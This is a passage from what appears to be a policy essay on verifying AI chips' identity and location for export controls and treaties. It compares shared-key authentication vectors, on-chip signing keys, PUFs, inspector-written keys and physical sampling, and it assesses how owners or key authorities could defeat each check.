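The authority could instead examine the report and give SG-1 only the result. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) describes this arrangement for a small device that can use only shared keys. The device being checked sends signed evidence to a trusted verifier, which returns an encrypted verdict containing the small device's random number. SG-1 would need no vectors, but the authority would have to be online, and SG-1 would have to accept a verdict on evidence it had not seen.

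| Check | What a correct result shows | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared answer, without timing | Something able to use K has answered | Forward the challenge to a chip elsewhere, or extract K |
| Prepared answer, with timing | Something that can use K, or already has the answer, is within the distance limit | Learn the challenge early, or extract K |
| Timed reply made with K_I | Something able to use K_I is within the distance limit | Steal K_I from the inspector, or extract K |
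| Report with a tag made with K_I | Something able to use K_I made this report after the inspector sent the random number | Tamper with the measuring circuit, steal K_I or extract K |

### Sites without an outside connection

Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. An inspector could bring the vectors to such a site on a laptop. One vector for each of 10,000 chips would take up 800 kilobytes.

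The laptop would act as the landmark. A chip in the building should reply in well under a millisecond, whereas forwarding the challenge from Singapore to China and back would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. The inspector could check the hashes on the spot and send the answers to the authority after leaving. But the inspector would learn nothing between visits, and the owner could remove the chips the day after one.

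Owners of such sites may worry that the check could leak secrets. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* raises this concern about its own design, which needs about 10 kilobytes of output. A prepared answer is only 16 bytes per chip and has one correct value. The owner could record each answer and later ask the authority for the correct one, which would expose a chip that had hidden data in its reply. A firmware report could hold more data, but the owner could read it before it leaves the site, since the tag does not encrypt it.

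### Lost counters

A chip that lost its sequence number would accept old challenges again. This would do little harm to the identity check, because the chip would only repeat an answer it had already given. But a thief with one of the inspector's old keys could replay the matching challenge, make the chip derive that key again and request new reports.

The chip therefore needs to record its sequence number permanently. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calculates that 2,000 antifuses would be enough to count daily licences for five years, so monthly checks would need far fewer. It warns that somebody might disable the external high-voltage source needed to write to antifuses. For this reason, the chip should not answer until it has recorded the new number.

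If the authority lost its counter instead, it could resynchronise with the chip as a 3G home network does with a SIM card. At an air-gapped site, the inspector would have to carry the chip's message out and return with new vectors.

Basing the numbers on dates would avoid most of these extra visits. 3GPP's *TS 33.102* (2022) includes an option to derive sequence numbers from a clock. For chips, the number could be based on the planned date of the check, so the authority could recalculate it after restoring an old backup.

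The same specification divides a card's record of used numbers into 32 slots, each with its own count. If each inspector had its own slot, one inspector could use its March vector without invalidating another's February vector. Giving forty governments a slot each would take one extra bit in the sequence number.

Unlike a phone, a chip that stays in one data centre could send its counter openly.

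### Replaced boards

Chips and their circuit boards sometimes fail. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year.

Because the key is inside the processor, a replacement chip has a new identity. The authority would have to register it, issue vectors for it and tell inspectors to stop expecting answers from the old chip.

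An owner could use this process to hide smuggling by reporting that a working chip had failed. Across the whole fleet, 900 failures in a year instead of 450 would stand out. But an owner of 500 chips would expect two or three failures a year, so four would not look suspicious. Inspectors could require owners to hand over failed chips, but a dead chip cannot answer a challenge, and the owner could put the smuggled chip's serial number on another chip that was dead. Inspectors would need a way to identify the chip physically.

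### Revocation

If someone extracts a chip's key, the authority can stop making vectors for that chip, but inspectors may already hold some, so the authority would also have to send them a list of chips whose answers no longer count. If someone steals a chip without extracting its key, inspectors should keep challenging it, because an answer could help them find it.

Withdrawing an inspector's access is harder. If the authority stopped trusting SG-1, SG-1 would still have its unused vectors. Another inspector could deliver a challenge that moved SG-1's slot past the last number issued to SG-1, and the chip would then reject all of SG-1's vectors. But every chip would have to receive such a challenge, and a chip that was switched off at the time would still accept the old vectors when it was switched back on. The authority could greatly reduce this problem by sending inspectors only one month's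 vectors at a time.

### Pairs measured from the chip itself

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations act as a secret. Before selling a chip, the factory sends the circuit many challenges and records the responses. Each challenge and its response can serve as an authentication vector, although the response is measured from the circuit rather than computed from a stored key.

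As with the software fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested, a smuggler would find no stored key to extract, but the authority would eventually run out of recorded pairs. It would then need the chips back to record more.

A factory that tested 1,000 chips at a time would take about 39 hours to record 60 pairs for each of the 100,000 chips using Tee and Happel's method. A purpose-built circuit could be much faster.

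Measurements also vary slightly between runs, and a change of one bit in the response would produce a completely different hash. Unless the chip corrected these errors first, the 5G method of giving inspectors only a hash would not work, and SG-1 would need the recorded response itself, as a GSM network does. SG-1 could then claim to have checked a chip that was not there, and anyone who stole its records could answer in the chip's place.

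It is also unclear how often honest chips would fail the check. Tee and Happel's perfect score with two runs has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%. In a fleet of 100,000 honest chips, a 1.5% failure rate would give inspectors 1,500 false alarms a month.

The authority could give each inspector different challenge-response pairs. As with answers prepared from a stored key, the challenges would have to stay secret until the check. Tee and Happel add that the challenges must be unpredictable and too numerous for the owner to try them all. The owner must also be unable to predict the responses with a model of the chip. Tee and Happel say that establishing this would take repeated attempts at attack.

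A PUF could instead supply K. With error correction, the chip could recreate the same key each time it started up, and the rest of the scheme would work as before. The authority could then make as many vectors as it needed and give inspectors only hashes. A thief could no longer read the key from a switched-off chip, but could still try to capture it while the chip was running or steal the authority's copy.

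## Whom the inspector would have to trust

A key authority would hold a copy of every chip's long-term key, K, so it could compute the correct answer to any challenge. An inspector who received a correct answer could tell only that it came from the chip, the authority or somebody who had obtained the key from one of them.

### How an authority could fake a chip

Suppose a government runs the key authority and declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips under a treaty. It then secretly moves 2,000 of the chips to another site for a forbidden training run. It replaces them with dummy servers and one cheap computer that stores the missing chips' keys in a 64-kilobyte file, at 32 bytes per key.

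When the inspector sends challenges to the missing chips, a computer with copies of their secret keys runs the same formulas the chips would have run and gives the correct answers. The replies arrive on time because the computer is in the building where the chips are supposed to be. It can also put valid tags on invented firmware reports. Longer keys would not help, since the computer already has the keys and doesn't need to break any cryptography.

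The authority could also make a real chip look missing. It could give the inspector a vector with a wrong tag, which would make the chip reject the challenge, or one with a wrong hash, which the chip's correct answer would not match. The inspector might then accuse an honest owner of smuggling, and the owner would need a physical inspection to prove it still had the chip.

### Signing keys that the maker never sees

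A chip can instead generate its own private signing key and release only the public key, which the maker certifies. The maker never has the private key, so it cannot impersonate an existing chip. A dishonest maker can still fake a nonexistent chip by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer and certifying the public key.

Secret keys help once the inspector has a list of the matching public keys. If the inspector recorded the public keys of all 10,000 chips when they arrived, the government could not remove 2,000 of them and have a cheap computer answer in their place without their secret keys. It could forward the inspector's challenges to the real chips at another site, but the delay would reveal this if the site were far enough away. Any fake chips the government made up later would not be on the list. It would have to add them before the inspector made the list, so the inspector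 would need to count and test the real chips at that point.

The advantage disappears if the maker generates the private key, injects it into the chip and keeps a copy. The maker can then sign for the chip as easily as a key authority can compute a MAC, and the inspector cannot tell the maker's signatures from the chip's. James Petrie points out that NVIDIA's key is on the chip, but that does not rule out a copy elsewhere.

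A maker could also rig the chip's random number generator so that its keys came from a secret seed. The keys would look random, but the maker could recompute all of them. Hash-based signatures would have the same weakness, since they also depend on secret random numbers.

### Why phone operators accept the risk

A Portuguese operator could simulate one of its own customers on the Polish network, but it would then owe the Polish operator for the simulated customer's calls. To the Polish operator, a correct answer is in effect a promise to pay, and it is equally good whether it came from a phone in Warsaw or a computer in Lisbon.

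A promise to pay does not establish the facts a chip inspector wants to know. If the government under inspection controls the authority, the inspector is relying on that government's word, and the cryptography adds no further assurance.

### Who finds out about an inspection

Under home confirmation, the inspector forwards each chip's answer to the authority. If SG-1, the inspector in the Singapore example, did this immediately, the authority would have a live record of its work. An official could warn an owner that SG-1 was checking chips nearby, and the owner might bring missing chips back in time. Rehman points out that nuclear inspections are random or come at very short notice to prevent this.

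SG-1 could keep its plans secret by getting vectors in batches. It should request them for all 100,000 chips in the scheme, even if it planned to check only 500, because a shorter request would show which chips it suspected. SG-1 could compare the answers with its own hashes, so the authority would not have to confirm them.

But the authority could not recall the batch, and without the answers it could not tell whether SG-1 had made the checks it reported. As a compromise, the authority could issue vectors monthly and have SG-1 forward all the answers at the end of the month. It could then confirm the checks, but too late to warn anyone about them.

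This would hide only the timing of future checks. The owner can see each challenge when it arrives.

### When the authority refuses to help

An inspector cannot make a SIM-style check without vectors from the authority. An authority in Washington might withhold vectors for chips in a country the United States had quarrelled with. It could blame a technical fault, and the inspector would struggle to disprove this. If the chips used signatures instead, an inspector that already had their public keys would need nothing more from the authority, though an owner could still prevent a check by unplugging a chip.

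A treaty could attach consequences to refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states could presume that an uncooperative party had broken the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. For example, the treaty might give the authority 24 hours to answer a signed request for vectors.

A missing reply from a chip is weaker evidence than a refusal by the authority, because the chip may not be running. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A penalty for missing replies could also punish an owner who is willing to cooperate but can't make the authority issue vectors.

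The authority could instead deposit a year's vectors with a neutral body, which would release them if the authority stopped responding. For monthly checks of 100,000 chips, the deposit would be 96 megabytes. It would protect inspections for a year, but it would also create another store for thieves to attack. A dishonest authority could also deposit useless vectors, which inspectors might not discover until they needed them.

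### Fear of a remote off-switch

Chip owners may fear that a key for checking a chip could also turn it off. China's internet regulator raised both possibilities when it summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export restrictions. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the US government had allowed NVIDIA to resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier.

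The regulator cited unnamed American experts and a call by US lawmakers for location tracking on exported chips. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator said that the "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies in NVIDIA's chips had matured. It asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents.

NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. It then published a longer statement in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA contrasts this with optional software that the customer controls.

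NVIDIA also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. The government planned to keep access to the chips' keys so that it could decrypt communications. A key authority for AI chips would be a similarly attractive target, because a single theft could expose every key. But while a stolen Clipper key could expose people's communications, a thief with K could impersonate a chip but not read its data, as long as the chip used K only for verification.

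As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, timing a chip's replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. A circuit that only computes answers cannot stop the rest of the chip. But an owner cannot easily confirm that the circuit does nothing else, and some published proposals combine checking a chip with controlling it. Petrie's licence blocks would stop a chip that had no valid licence, and Ansari describes another proposal that would halt a chip after a set amount of computing. These proposals make it easier to understand the concern that the H20 had an off-switch, but they are not evidence that it did.

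Designers could reduce the concern by not connecting the verification circuit to the chip's power or clock and by letting owners' experts examine the design. Removing the SETTINGS field from the scheme for SG-1, or publishing a short list of the instructions the field may carry, would make it harder to hide a command.

Legal limits could help too. CSIS says the original Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

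None of these measures would remove the power a chipmaker already has through firmware. NVIDIA could sign an update that stopped a chip from working, whether or not the chip had a verification key. An owner could decline the update but might then miss security fixes.

### An older problem: sensors for nuclear test bans

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, studied how hostile countries could trust data from treaty monitoring. One country might place seismic sensors on another's territory to detect underground nuclear tests. The host could replace the signal of an explosion with a quiet one, and the monitoring country could use the equipment to send out other secrets. Whichever country supplied the equipment could have rigged it.

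If each sensor puts a MAC on its readings and shares the key only with the monitoring country, the host cannot forge a reading to hide an explosion. But the monitoring country could forge a reading that shows one, and the host could not prove it was forged, because a third country cannot tell from the MAC whether the sensor or the monitoring country made it. If the host also had the key, it could forge readings too.

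Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) presents a solution, developed over nearly two decades, that links two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. In a simple version, the host's unit would sign a reading, and the monitoring country's unit would then sign both the reading and the host's signature.

Each country has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties collude. The data can stay readable, so the host can see what the equipment is sending. Third countries can also check that the data is authentic.

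Simmons assumed that the sensor worked properly and that any cheating would involve the data it produced. That may be reasonable for a seismometer that both sides have examined before lowering it into a borehole, but much less so for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, made by one side's industry. Still, the idea of giving each party its own part of the system suggests a remedy for chips, which is to add a key that the inspector controls.

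### Letting inspectors enrol the chips

Inspectors could write their own keys into chips at the data centre, with the owner watching:

1. The owner gives the inspector a list of the chips.
2. The inspector disconnects each server from the network and has its chips run a demanding calculation within a time limit. A cheap substitute could not finish in time.
3. The inspector connects a small device directly to each chip and writes a random key, J, into an empty slot, which the chip then locks.
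4. The inspector sends a challenge, checks the answer and takes a copy of J home.

The inspector would then be its own key authority for those chips. Another authority could not use K to produce an answer that required J. It also could not withhold challenges or learn when the next check would happen. At ten minutes per chip, enrolling 10,000 chips would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a week's work for 40 people.

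The owner might worry that the inspector's device would install something harmful. The inspector could bring several identical devices and let the owner choose one for the job and take another apart. To guard against false accusations, the chip could tag its reports with both J and K, much as in the scheme for SG-1. Neither the inspector nor the authority could then forge both tags alone.

The largest remaining risk is that the maker, who designed the slot that stores J, added a hidden circuit that could reveal the key to the owner. Inspectors could open some chips and compare them with the published design, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned chip against its design as an open research problem.

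Enrolment would be simpler with signatures. The inspector would watch each chip generate a signing key, then record the public key. Nobody would need to carry a secret, and one visit could serve forty governments, since they could all use the same list of public keys. The inspector would still have to trust the chip's random number generator and its protection of the private key. For governments that distrust each other, this would be better than a SIM-style scheme, because no authority would hold a key it could use to impersonate the chip.

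### Checking a sample in person

Inspectors could also examine a random sample of chips, disconnecting each chip's server and making it do real work, as they did at enrolment. If dummies had replaced 2,000 of 10,000 declared chips, checking 20 at random would find at least one dummy about 99% of the time. If dummies had replaced only 100, inspectors would need to check about 294 chips for a 95% chance of finding one.

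*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Remote checks between visits could catch a smuggler who moved chips after the inspectors left, but not a government that controlled the key authority and could simulate the missing chips.

Visits would therefore have to be frequent enough to catch a violation in progress. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on uses of thousands of chips for several months, so inspectors making random monthly visits would have several chances to find a gap of that size. The paper also describes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which depend on the chips' keys.

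The table compares the arrangements, assuming that nobody has extracted a key from a chip and that the chip has no hidden way of leaking one. An owner can always refuse a remote check by unplugging the chip.

| Arrangement | Who could deceive the inspector with a forged answer | Who else could refuse a check | Who else would learn of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key, with one vector at a time and home confirmation | The key authority | The key authority | The key authority, immediately |
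| Shared key, with vectors in batches | The key authority | The key authority, once the batch runs out | Nobody, until the inspector forwards the answers |
| Signing key that the maker injected and copied | The maker | Nobody | Nobody |
| Signing key generated on the chip | Nobody, for chips already on the inspector's list, but the maker could certify fake new ones | Nobody | Nobody |
| Shared key that the inspector wrote into the chip | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
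| Physical inspection of a sample | Nobody, if the inspector tests the chips' computing power directly | The host country | The host country |

### Allies, customers and rivals

A SIM-style scheme works best when a false answer would also harm the authority that holds the keys. This can be true when one country exports chips to another. Suppose the US government held the keys of exported chips and a Malaysian regulator used authentication vectors to check the chips. The US government would have no reason to fake an answer that hid smuggling it wanted to stop, and the regulator could investigate local companies without holding any of the keys.

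An exporter can also stop selling to a customer that refuses inspections. Jensen Huang said in December 2026 that NVIDIA had stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Malaysian data centre operator, in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). But ending sales does not recover chips the customer already has. Customers would also need protection against false accusations and remote shut-offs.

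The model could also work between allies, because they have less reason to deceive each other about their chips. They might still worry about depending on a foreign authority. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly over concerns about US control through embedded software. If the authority stopped cooperating, a reserve of vectors would give an ally some time to find another way to check chips.

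Whether rivals could trust the checks depends on who holds the keys and whose chips need checking. If only the United States held the keys of American chips in China, it could believe the chips' answers, because China could not compute them. But China could not rely on an American key holder to verify American chips in Texas, nor could the United States rely on a Chinese one to verify Huawei chips in China.

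A joint authority could split each key among several governments so that no government could compute a chip's response alone, but this would fail if the chipmaker had kept a copy of the key. For a treaty between rivals, random physical inspections and witnessed enrolment of signing keys would provide better evidence than SIM-style checks. Those checks could still help both governments catch smugglers acting without either government's support.
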